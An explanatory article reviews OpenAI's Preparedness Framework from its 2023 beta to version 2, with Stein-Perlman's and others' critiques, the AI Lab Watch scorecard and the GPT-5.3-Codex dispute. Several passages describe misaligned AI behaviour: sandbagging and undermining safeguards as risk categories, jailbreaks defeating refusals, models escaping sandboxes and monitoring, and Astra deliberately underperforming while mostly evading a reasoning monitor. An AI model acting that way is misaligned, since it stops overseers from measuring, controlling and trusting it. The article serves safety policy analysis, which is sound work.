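# AI Lab Watch on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from the 2023 beta to version 2

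## The framework and the scorecard

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's published policy for testing its AI models for severely dangerous capabilities and safeguarding against them. OpenAI issued the first version, a beta, on 18 December 2023 and a rewrite, version 2, on 15 April 2025. Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a one-person watchdog site called AI Lab Watch, reviewed version 2 there in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He called it "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate, especially for misalignment risks" (the risk that a model itself acts against its developers' intentions). He found the structure more sensible and was glad that OpenAI now considered misaligned models at work inside the company. But he thought the document "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI had written so little about how strong the evidence for its safeguards must be.

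Several AI companies have such policies. Anthropic calls its version a responsible scaling policy, and Stein-Perlman also used that name for OpenAI's beta in his December 2023 post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. He approved of the basic idea that a company should test for dangerous capabilities, decide in advance what it must do about security, release and further training in response to each result, and do this in public. A day later he withdrew most of his praise for the beta because he thought its danger levels were far too high, but he still liked the structure.

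In version 2, OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Most everyday misuse, including ordinary fraud and offensive output, falls below that threshold, and OpenAI deals with it under other policies.

### How the beta worked

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) listed four risk categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which included a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself or do AI research without people. OpenAI would grade a model Low, Medium, High or Critical in each category. For persuasion, the scale ran from text about as persuasive as a low-quality article to text that could get almost anyone to act against their own interest. OpenAI also committed to keep looking for dangers outside the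 list, under the heading "unknown unknowns".

OpenAI would give every model two grades per category by running the same tests on different versions of it. The pre-mitigation grade was for the model without safety measures. To approximate the worst case, OpenAI would also test copies that it had fine-tuned (trained further) for the particular misuse, though Stein-Perlman later wrote that OpenAI ignored this part. The post-mitigation grade was for the model with safety measures, such as training to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI would test models before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute, a measure of training effort, more than doubled.

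OpenAI would not deploy a model with a post-mitigation grade above Medium in any category, and would not develop a model further while its post-mitigation grade was above High. If a model's pre-mitigation grade was High or above, OpenAI would strengthen its protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because a thief who has the weights can bypass the company's safety measures.

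One example scenario in the beta goes through the whole process. OpenAI's Preparedness team, which runs the tests, rates a newly trained model High in persuasion before mitigation. An internal Safety Advisory Group accepts the finding, which blocks release and requires the company to secure the model against theft, in this case probably by foreign disinformation groups. The teams propose mitigations, the company's leadership approves them, and the board does not overrule them. In further tests, the mitigated model scores Medium. A qualified outside auditor confirms the result, if OpenAI can find one, and OpenAI releases the model.

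The second grade is very important here. Stein-Perlman pointed out that safeguards mostly work when a tester asks a question directly, but users can still get around them with a jailbreak, a prompt built to defeat a model's refusals. A mitigated model could therefore test at Medium and remain High for anyone determined enough to jailbreak it. He called the approach "deeply confused". OpenAI came to much the same view, and in the change log of version 2 it describes re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model as "flawed".

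### How version 2 works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaces the single post-mitigation grade with separate assessments of what a model can do and whether its safeguards are good enough.

| | Beta (December 2023) | Version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; persuasion; model autonomy | Tracked: biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement. Five Research Categories besides |
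| Levels | Low, Medium, High, Critical | High, Critical |
| How OpenAI judges safeguards | Repeats the capability tests on the mitigated model | Assesses each safeguard and its effectiveness |
| Condition for release | Post-mitigation grade of Medium or below | For a High model, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Condition for further development | Post-mitigation grade of High or below | For a Critical model, sufficient safeguards during development; a halt until OpenAI has specified them |
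| Final decision | Leadership; the board can reverse it | Leadership; a board committee reviews, and the board can reverse it |

A capability becomes a Tracked Category, with tests and required safeguards, if the risk it creates meets five criteria. There must be a plausible causal path to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, new (nobody could have caused it with the tools of about 2021), and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research) met the criteria.

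The five Research Categories are capabilities that OpenAI studies but does not yet tie to firm requirements. Long-range Autonomy means carrying out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. Sandbagging means behaving differently in a test than in real use, which makes the test result misleading. Autonomous Replication and Adaptation covers a model that can survive, copy itself and gather resources, and Undermining Safeguards covers one that deceives its overseers or sabotages the controls on it. The fifth is Nuclear and Radiological capabilities, which the beta included among its main categories. OpenAI removed Persuasion from the framework, saying that it did not fit the definition of severe harm and that the company would handle it through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

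The two remaining levels have general definitions. High capabilities significantly increase the risk from existing routes to severe harm, while Critical ones open a route with no ready precedent. OpenAI dropped Low and Medium, saying they had played no part in its operations. Version 2 allows the release of a High model, but this is less permissive than it looks, because the beta also allowed the release of a model with High capabilities once mitigations had lowered its second grade to Medium. Version 2 makes a larger change to what OpenAI has to show.

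Before a release, staff run the model through "Scalable Evaluations", automated tests with score levels set in advance as warning signs. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "Deep Dive", which might involve probing by human experts or a laboratory study. The group considers the preset scores but isn't bound by them, because OpenAI also allows for "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

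If the model is rated High, OpenAI prepares a Safeguards Report that lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the remaining risk. The group then recommends release, asks for more evaluation, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes others. OpenAI does not define "sufficiently" with a number or grade, and much of Stein-Perlman's criticism starts from that omission.

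Version 2 also covers AI agents that only OpenAI's own staff use, if they represent a substantial jump in capability. In the beta, "deployment" meant release outside the company, which Stein-Perlman regretted at the time, noting that Anthropic's policy also counted internal use. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's announcement of version 2, describes the changes as "targeted improvements", but this undersells the new categories, new levels and new way of judging safeguards. When OpenAI later published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices line up with Californian and European rules, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

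### Who decides

The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the CEO or a person the CEO designates, makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. Leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. It can decide without the group, which both versions say has no power to "filibuster". The group also recommends changes to the framework, and leadership decides whether to adopt them. The board of directors is the check on leadership. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

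Most of this dates from the beta. According to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), the CEO would make day-to-day decisions and the board would be kept informed. The board's position has weakened a little since then. Version 2 omits OpenAI's 2023 commitments to send the board the relevant documentation without being asked and to consult it on appointments to the advisory group.

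In 2023 Stein-Perlman welcomed the board's power to overrule management as something AI companies rarely commit to. By 2025 he advised readers to "model OpenAI as doing whatever leadership wants", and did not expect the advisory group, the committee or the board to object successfully. This prediction about people's behavior relies on his view that OpenAI drops its promises when they become inconvenient. The text of version 2 also gives it some support, because only the board can stop the CEO and nothing obliges the board to examine any particular release.

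### AI Lab Watch and its score for OpenAI

Stein-Perlman launched his site on 30 April 2024. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, Stein-Perlman (2024) described it as unincorporated, unfunded, unaffiliated and "just me". He told a commenter that the original plan had involved getting public attention, but that he had realised some weeks earlier he was not on track to get it. He said he was launching largely to find out whether the project was worth continuing.

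He collected actions that AI companies could take to improve safety and then looked for public information on what each company was doing. He grouped the criteria into categories, and weighted the criteria and categories by their importance for safety and by how much they reveal about a company. He wrote on the site that "I endorse the words more than the numbers" and called the scores and weights "largely judgment calls".

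Relying on public information also distorts the scorecard in places. A commenter on the launch post said that Google seemed to have better information security than OpenAI or Anthropic. Stein-Perlman agreed and said he had trouble finding objective criteria that would reflect this.

The version of AI Lab Watch's scorecard dated 13 July, three months after version 2 of the framework, had seven categories. The last column here shows OpenAI's score in each category multiplied by the category's weight.

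| Category | Weight | OpenAI's score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 32% | 8.64 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 2% | 0.42 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 37% | 5.18 |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 5% | 0.60 |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 0% | 0.00 |
| Risk information sharing | 8% | 32% | 2.56 |
| Planning | 6% | 0% | 0.00 |
| Total | 100% | | 17.40 |

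The site showed OpenAI's total score as 17%, behind Anthropic at 27% and Google DeepMind at 21%. Meta came next with 5%. Half of OpenAI's points came from risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and preparations to check how models behave when the stakes are high. Scheming, misuse, extreme security and planning together carried just over half the weight but earned OpenAI about one point. The other companies also did badly in those four categories. Most of Anthropic's ten-point lead over OpenAI came from risk assessment and safety research.

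The weights reflect Stein-Perlman's own worries. Scheming, in which a model fakes good behaviour and subverts safety measures to gain power, counts for a fifth of the total, and many people would give it less. Removing that category and scaling the remaining weights up to 100% would leave the ranking unchanged, with Anthropic at about 34%, DeepMind at 24% and OpenAI at 21%. At the launch in 2024, a commenter noted that the site rated OpenAI and Anthropic as the least bad companies. OpenAI later fell behind DeepMind, but the two rankings are not comparable because Stein-Perlman reworked the categories in between.

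Stein-Perlman's 17% is a grade for what OpenAI does, not for the Preparedness Framework. None of the seven categories covers the quality of a policy document, and OpenAI scored zero for planning when version 2 was already in force. The site had a page listing the companies' commitments, but he wrote in *AI companies commitments* that it was "not connected to the scorecard". He assessed the framework itself in his posts.

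Others have graded the documents themselves. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), at SaferAI, assessed the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries. A company's grade for its document can differ from its grade for its conduct, since it may neglect a careful policy or take precautions that it never put in writing.

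AI Lab Watch did not follow version 2 through many releases. Stein-Perlman wrote on the site that he was no longer maintaining it as of September 2025, though he might return or hand it to someone else. Other organizations have continued to publish company scorecards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades safety frameworks separately, gave OpenAI a C+ for its framework and a C overall, down from a C+ overall the previous winter. Anthropic again ranked first, with a C+, and OpenAI scored slightly ahead of DeepMind.

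## Promises to publish, audit and test

Stein-Perlman first responded to the beta in December 2023 by writing that "today is a good day for AI safety", and he expected to be happy with the finished version. Some of the details, such as how OpenAI would monitor real-world misuse, persuaded him that the company was thinking seriously about safety. He reversed his view a day later because he worried that a system could very plausibly "kill everyone without reaching Critical in any category", which would be a fatal flaw in a framework like this. He asked for counterarguments and still preferred the beta to no policy. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, wrote in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that he was very happy the framework existed but thought the Critical thresholds were too high.

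Stein-Perlman found other gaps in the beta besides its omission of internal use. In its one sentence on alignment, OpenAI asked for "dependable evidence" that a model with Critical capabilities would not start Critical-level tasks without explicit instructions, but did not say what evidence would be enough. Stein-Perlman also could not tell how the framework applied to models that OpenAI shared with its partner Microsoft. If Microsoft could deploy them freely, even a great framework would not prevent a dangerous release. OpenAI did not mention Microsoft in version 2 either.

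The tests in the beta were only illustrations, with an X in place of each score, and OpenAI had not yet launched the scorecard that the beta described. The release of GPT-4o, five months after the beta, gave outsiders their first good look at how OpenAI was applying the framework.

### The public scorecard

In the beta, OpenAI promised to maintain a frequently updated scorecard grading each risk category before and after mitigation. Stein-Perlman reads this as a promise to publish the scorecard, which seems fair. OpenAI did not use the word "public", but the scorecard was one of the three main parts of a published document.

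OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and said only that the model did not score above Medium in any category. Stein-Perlman suspected that it had not decided between Low and Medium for some categories. In late July a "Risk Scorecard" section dated 8 May appeared on the GPT-4o web page. It contained a single overall rating of Medium, before and after mitigation. In early August Stein-Perlman objected that OpenAI had promised a grade for every category and had still published nothing about how it tested the model.

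The delay bothered him less than OpenAI's failure to admit it. If the company had said it was behind schedule and explained its current plan, he wrote, "that would probably be fine". Instead it was taking public credit for applying the framework to GPT-4o. One could reply that the document was a beta and set no deadline for the scorecard, which would excuse the delay but not answer the complaint about taking credit.

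Five days after his post, OpenAI published the full report. The *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) rated the model Low for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy, and just over the threshold for Medium for persuasion. GPT-4o's political articles and chatbots were no more persuasive overall than professional human writing, but they did better in three of twelve comparisons. Given ten attempts at each hacking challenge, the model solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level.

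In *GPT-4o System Card*, a post named after OpenAI's report, Stein-Perlman (2024) wrote "At last" and congratulated OpenAI, but wanted it to share at least a sample of the hacking tasks. He also noticed that, according to OpenAI's graph, GPT-4o clearly helped people with biological threat tasks, though OpenAI did not say so in words.

The report is mainly about the model's voice features, which outside testers were still examining in late June. This may explain part of the twelve-week wait, but OpenAI could have published four one-word grades in May.

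OpenAI then published system cards for several more models, though not always at launch. Its *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), written ahead of a summit in Paris that February, listed cards for o1, Sora and Operator. The company had already introduced deep research, a tool that browses the web and writes reports, and promised a card for it before expanding access. When that card came out, OpenAI said it had used the time before the wider release for more testing.

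Version 2 has no scorecard. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the new version, describes the Capabilities Report as the scorecard under a new name. But staff write that report for the Safety Advisory Group, and OpenAI chooses what to publish from it.

### Independent audits

OpenAI also promised in the beta that "qualified, independent third-parties" would audit its scorecard tests and mitigations. The auditors would either reproduce the findings or review the methods. The advisory group would decide how often to hold audits, and leadership or the board could also ask for one, but OpenAI set no minimum. Stein-Perlman had wanted a stronger commitment from the start, and in April 2025 he wrote on AI Lab Watch that OpenAI had ignored even this one.

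Outsiders did test OpenAI's models in that period. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, ran GPT-4o on 77 long tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general research. Apollo Research tested GPT-4o for the abilities a model would need to scheme against its developers. Both tested it after OpenAI had released the text version, and Stein-Perlman thought testing before release would have been much better. The American and British AI safety institutes later evaluated o1-preview and o1.

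In its February 2025 update, OpenAI counted the work of METR, Apollo and the institutes towards its safety commitments. That work was useful, but they were running their own tests, whereas an auditor would have checked whether OpenAI's grades were right. OpenAI mentioned no such audit. "Ignored" therefore seems a fair description, although a promise with no minimum frequency is hard to break literally.

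In version 2, OpenAI promises to bring in outside evaluators "if we deem that a deployment warrants" deeper testing, and only when this is "available and feasible". A similar clause covers having outsiders test its safeguards by attacking them, and the advisory group may ask independent experts for an opinion. Stein-Perlman called the new wording "weaker but more honest" than the old. OpenAI has dropped an obligation it wasn't meeting, and nobody outside the company can now require a review.

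OpenAI did seek an outside review before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. METR (2025) reviewed the methods of OpenAI's safety tests and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of them. METR counted eight, plus one urgent item that it considered partly addressed. A review of methods is one of the two kinds of audit OpenAI had described in the beta, so METR's review was closer to the original promise than the outside tests of GPT-4o were.

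The review was still narrow, because OpenAI limited it to recommendations that the company could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was wise. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request METR removed a reference to differences between the published research and an earlier draft.

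### Tests on fine-tuned models

A model may do badly on a dangerous task because it refuses, or because nobody has trained it for that kind of work. A determined attacker might be able to fix either problem, so OpenAI promised in the beta to test fine-tuned versions of its models. Stein-Perlman believed OpenAI had ignored that promise.

The GPT-4o card gives some reason to doubt this. OpenAI wrote that it had tried various methods of bringing out the model's abilities, "including custom training where relevant". In the biology study, it randomly assigned experts and novices to work with the internet, with GPT-4o, or with a research-only version specially trained not to refuse risky questions. Removing refusals is only part of bringing out a model's abilities, because it doesn't make the model better at biology. OpenAI did not say which other tests involved custom training.

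Steven Adler, who led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI according to his Lawfare author page, examined the public evidence in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*. He found that OpenAI was the only company to have promised tests on task-specific versions of its models, which he called laudable, but that its reports did not make clear that it was keeping that promise. This description fits the evidence better than saying that OpenAI ignored the promise. A commenter on his post, who had worked on early plans for such tests in 2022, recalled warning colleagues that the effort would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of it.

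In version 2, OpenAI instead aims to match what a likely attacker could do with the access OpenAI offers. Its testers use the model's strongest settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that almost never refuses. OpenAI mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what to do "if the weights will be released".

There is a sensible argument for this. Customers who reach a model through OpenAI's servers cannot fine-tune it unless OpenAI offers that service, and OpenAI treats adding such a service as a change that may need a new assessment. But a thief with the weights could fine-tune the model freely. Fine-tuning can also expose abilities that a model is hiding in tests, or that users will find later with better prompts.

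Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quoted Adler's complaint that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was happy overall to see an update. In the change log for version 2, OpenAI disclosed that it was giving lower priority to safety drills, another promise from the beta. But "quietly" is fair, because OpenAI did not mention there that it had dropped the general promise of fine-tuned tests or weakened the one about audits. The log covers only "key changes", though these were surely among them. Stein-Perlman had found much the same fault in the scorecard episode.

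For gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI did run the kind of test it had described in the beta. Because it planned to release the weights, it fine-tuned the model for misuse in biology and cybersecurity. On METR's advice, it added laboratory protocols containing deliberate errors to the training data, to make the training more like ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can spot mistakes in such protocols. It also published results for a version trained only to stop refusing, which helps readers tell whether a model is refusing a task or is unable to do it. METR judged that OpenAI had followed all four of its urgent recommendations on bringing out the model's abilities.

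### Forecasts

Better security and other safeguards take time to build, so OpenAI wanted warning before a model became dangerous. In the beta, OpenAI promised research into how models' dangerous capabilities grow as the models get larger. It also said the Preparedness team would report monthly to the advisory group, leadership and the board, and warn them of expected changes in risk.

OpenAI was supposed to act on its forecasts. In one example scenario, the team discovers a better way of prompting and predicts that a model in training will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI must not continue the training until it has put mitigations in place. The monthly reports were internal, so it is hard for outsiders to know how far OpenAI kept this promise.

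Stein-Perlman wrote that version 2 "hardly mentions" forecasting and that the beta was better on this. Version 2 still uses forecasts in a few places. OpenAI will start work on safeguards if a system seems likely to cross a threshold, and may apply the framework to a model during development if its forecasts justify that. Models that it expects to reach Critical need extra safeguards. But version 2 drops the monthly reports and the promised research into scaling trends. Stein-Perlman also regretted that OpenAI had no safety buffer, a margin for abilities that the tests miss, which might have partly made up for weaker forecasting.

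### What OpenAI publishes now

In version 2, OpenAI makes a fairly specific promise about disclosure. For "major deployments", it will publish the scope of its testing, its evaluations in each Tracked Category and its reasons for deploying the model. If the model has passed a High threshold, OpenAI will also describe the safeguards. It may redact or summarise any of this to protect safety or intellectual property.

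On AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman called the promise "nice", but he expected OpenAI to keep sharing about as much as before, which he thought inadequate. He also pointed out that the promise leaves out the Research Categories, including Long-range Autonomy, which might determine whether a model needs misalignment safeguards. Elsewhere in version 2, OpenAI says it will share summaries of its research on those categories "where feasible", but this doesn't commit it to reporting results for any particular model.

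OpenAI said in its announcement that it would keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release". That same week it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group, told Goldman and Kahn that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful models. The first system card under version 2 was OpenAI's report on o3 and o4-mini.

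When OpenAI does publish a report, readers may still be unable to tell why the results mean that a model is safe. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, June 2025) made this criticism of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with o3 as one example. OpenAI had said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would put them at High. It reported four biology tests of o3. The model did so well on the first that OpenAI thought the test was nearing the end of its usefulness, and it matched or substantially beat human experts on the other three. Stein-Perlman thought these results suggested that o3 did have dangerous capabilities. OpenAI did not explain why it believed otherwise, or what result would have changed its mind.

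His cybersecurity example was deep research, which solved 70% of professional-level hacking challenges without internet access. GPT-4o had solved 1% the previous August, though the two sets of challenges may have differed. OpenAI said its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional challenges, but did not say what score would be sufficient.

Stein-Perlman also thought companies were underestimating their models. For example, OpenAI allowed only one attempt at AI research tasks, while a real user can often try several times and keep the best answer. On OpenAI's coding interview questions, GPT-4o scored 63% with one attempt and 95% with a hundred.

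Four months later, METR's account of the gpt-oss review supported the main complaint. METR had urged OpenAI to set out clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI first replied that it used "a holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not tell METR what they were or how it had chosen them. METR suggested that OpenAI could at least show its current thresholds to the public or outside reviewers before each round of tests.

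METR offered a possible explanation for the o3 decision. ProtocolQA was the only one of the four biology tests on which o3 had not outperformed the experts, so its result may have strongly influenced the decision.

A commenter on Stein-Perlman's review defended high thresholds on more general grounds. Current tests demand little long-term memory or learning on the job, so a model can score well and still be of limited use for a real project. This is a reasonable argument for caution about test scores, but OpenAI would have to make it openly, and say how far it was discounting the scores, before anyone could check it.

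Under the heading "So what?", Stein-Perlman wrote in the comments that "maybe dangerous capability evals don't really matter". He did not expect the results to have much influence on companies' safeguards or their decisions about training and release, and he could not really see governments using them either. He had written the review because some experts knew about the problem and nobody had yet set it out. Version 2 requires OpenAI to add safeguards when it rates a model High. But OpenAI keeps its thresholds private and can weigh them against other evidence, so it has considerable freedom to decide that a model falls short of High.

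## Which capabilities count and what they trigger

OpenAI can rate a model High or Critical only for the dangers it has decided to track. The five criteria in version 2 for tracking a risk are that it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable". A familiar kind of harm can still count as "net new" if AI lets different people cause it, or makes it larger or cheaper to cause.

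A risk must meet all five criteria to be tracked, so OpenAI can leave out a serious danger if it is hard to measure. Mowshowitz objected to this in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He thought it was hopeless to defend only against threats that somebody can describe in detail, and he wanted Long-range Autonomy and Autonomous Replication to be Tracked Categories. OpenAI had made them Research Categories because it considered their threat models immature. Stein-Perlman thought the Research Categories seemed good, but he worried that models would undermine safeguards without anyone noticing and that OpenAI had no real plan for this.

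The two critics also disagreed about the beta's "unknown unknowns" heading. Stein-Perlman was glad that OpenAI dropped it, because it had never made sense to him and OpenAI had ignored it. Mowshowitz thought its whole purpose was to make OpenAI take threats seriously before anyone had identified them.

### Persuasion

OpenAI also argued that many problems with persuasion need a society-wide response, such as laws on tracing where digital content comes from.

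On AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman wrote that the removal "seems right to me". He was somewhat worried about manipulation and deception, but less about models changing people's views, which had been OpenAI's focus.

Mowshowitz strongly disagreed. He guessed that persuasion had failed the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion, since people can usually stop a harm that builds slowly. But a very persuasive model could talk people out of stopping such a harm, or convince them that it isn't persuasive. This is a good argument about models near the beta's Critical level, but a weaker one about models rated Medium, like GPT-4o.

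Goldman and Kahn found other experts divided. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution said OpenAI was ignoring the danger to children and to people in authoritarian states. An AI safety researcher who asked not to be named thought usage rules were a reasonable way to handle persuasion, because it is hard to test before release and less clear-cut than help with a weapon.

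The difficulty of testing persuasion is a reason not to track it, but does not explain why OpenAI removed it altogether. OpenAI did not say why persuasion could not be a Research Category.

A year later, OpenAI returned to part of the subject for legal reasons. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, announced on 28 May 2026 (OpenAI, 2026), covers "harmful manipulation", including influence operations and election interference. The framework sets three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. It sets none for manipulation, so no level of manipulative ability obliges OpenAI to apply a particular safeguard. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as "exploratory" and still prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

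### The High thresholds

The thresholds in version 2 are short descriptions of what a model can do, and each High threshold triggers its own set of safeguards.

| Category | High | Critical | What High triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production process without people | Security controls; misuse safeguards before release |
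| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, including by automating them | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a general goal | Security controls; misuse safeguards for release; misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment |
| AI self-improvement | Helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research; one sign would be new model generations in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, for several months | Security controls |

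Stein-Perlman complained that OpenAI's biological threshold did not say how many novices a model must help, so it could mean 0.01% of them or all of them. OpenAI's tests do not settle this, because comparing a model with experts on written questions doesn't show what share of novices could make a weapon with its help. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests for High on OpenAI's September 2026 model Astra, each with a preset score based on expert performance. On ProtocolQA the preset score was 54%, the 80th percentile among 19 scientists with doctorates. Astra got 45%, even with its refusals counted as correct, but it passed the preset scores on the other three tests and OpenAI treated it as High. Publishing these scores goes some way towards what METR had asked for.

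He found the cyber threshold vague and worried about the word "automating". Models might give human hackers an enormous boost well before the models could do the work alone, which he thought would also be scary. OpenAI could reply that "including" leaves room for other ways of removing a bottleneck, though OpenAI gives no example of one. Mowshowitz worried that the High threshold was too high and that models might then move quickly from High to Critical. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and rated one Critical less than seven months later.

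Stein-Perlman accepted only the self-improvement threshold. He wrote that it was "not too high" and that models below it were not scary in this respect. But he wanted High self-improvement to trigger misalignment safeguards inside the company, whereas OpenAI requires only security controls. Mowshowitz questioned using 2024 as the baseline. He thought that models were already very close to High when version 2 came out, if measured against 2021. Astra was still below the threshold in September 2026, according to the system card.

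Stein-Perlman considered biological and cyber misuse relatively low-stakes when a company serves a model from its own computers, because he expected small-scale misuse to come first and the company could then withdraw the model. This helps explain why he was more concerned about misalignment.

### Lower bounds and the safety buffer

A model that solves 60% of a set of tasks in testing might solve more with better elicitation. OpenAI accepts this in version 2 and treats the result of any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

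Stein-Perlman replied that "the whole point is to upper-bound capabilities". To rule out High, OpenAI has to show what a model can't do. Testers can do this by adding a safety buffer to the model's score, based on a conservative estimate of how much the score could rise with better elicitation. If High began at 70% and the buffer was 15 points, a model that scored 60% would count as High. OpenAI wrote that it takes the uncertainty into account, but it did not give a margin.

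He also thought that if OpenAI was not going to delay releases, a buffer would be better in practice than trying to do all the testing before a launch. OpenAI had rushed tests in the past to finish them in time.

OpenAI has since taken some precautions with a similar effect. The *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions "appropriate safety margins" and gives the example that OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out. This is a kind of buffer, but OpenAI does not say how large it is.

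A margin for better elicitation may also be too small if a model deliberately underperforms. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra got wrong on purpose, compared with nearly 100% for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI wrote that if Astra ever did this covertly, rather than on instruction, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

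### When misalignment safeguards apply

High cyber capability is the only case where version 2 clearly requires misalignment safeguards, and even there Stein-Perlman found the wording confusing. The difficulty comes from three entries in OpenAI's tables.

The list of safeguards for High cyber capability includes the line "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", which applies to large-scale internal deployment. This line does not mention autonomy, but the neighbouring description of the risk does. There OpenAI explains that, "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model able to get past sandboxes and monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk. The third entry, in the table of Research Categories, covers models that have Long-range Autonomy and are High or Critical in any Tracked Category. For these, OpenAI would "require a 'misalignment'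 safeguards report". That would extend the requirement to biology and self-improvement, but OpenAI lists it only as a "potential response".

Stein-Perlman concluded that the safeguards might apply only to models that also had Long-range Autonomy, though he wrote that "it's not clear". He also doubted whether OpenAI would measure that capability. Mowshowitz read the cyber requirement as unconditional and was puzzled that it did not also apply to models with High biological or self-improvement capabilities.

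### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The wording became important on 5 February 2026, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The model had passed the preset thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests. It completed 80% of the scenarios in one test, a set of simulated attacks on computer networks, up from 53% for the previous Codex model. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model was High, but could not rule it out.

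OpenAI had been monitoring its internal use of Codex for several months, but only after the fact, and it acknowledged in the card that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. In a note, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that the framework was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only when High cyber capability occurred together with long-range autonomy, and that it would clarify this in future versions.

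The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules and therefore the law. SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, requires large AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the group also argued OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already topped rankings for autonomous work. The group thought that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

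OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance". It said that proxy tests had shown no long-range autonomy and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. In a later article for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher wrote that Mowshowitz and Adler had reached the same conclusion.

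The critics' reading fits the text better. OpenAI's appendix on misalignment lists a lack of autonomy as one way to meet the requirement, with tests of Long-range Autonomy as the evidence. There would be little reason to include this if the requirement applied only to autonomous models. On this reading, OpenAI could have written a report arguing that GPT-5.3-Codex was not autonomous enough to be dangerous. But that would have required good tests, and OpenAI admitted in the system card that it did "not currently have robust evaluations" for long-range autonomy. The card also includes some evidence that the model could work autonomously. The American government's AI testing centre found it still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours, although this doesn't show that it could run a whole attack without direction.

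Stein-Perlman, a critic with no wish to excuse OpenAI, also found the text unclear, so the company did not simply invent the ambiguity afterward. But he pointed it out publicly in his April 2025 review, ten months before OpenAI "recently realized" it.

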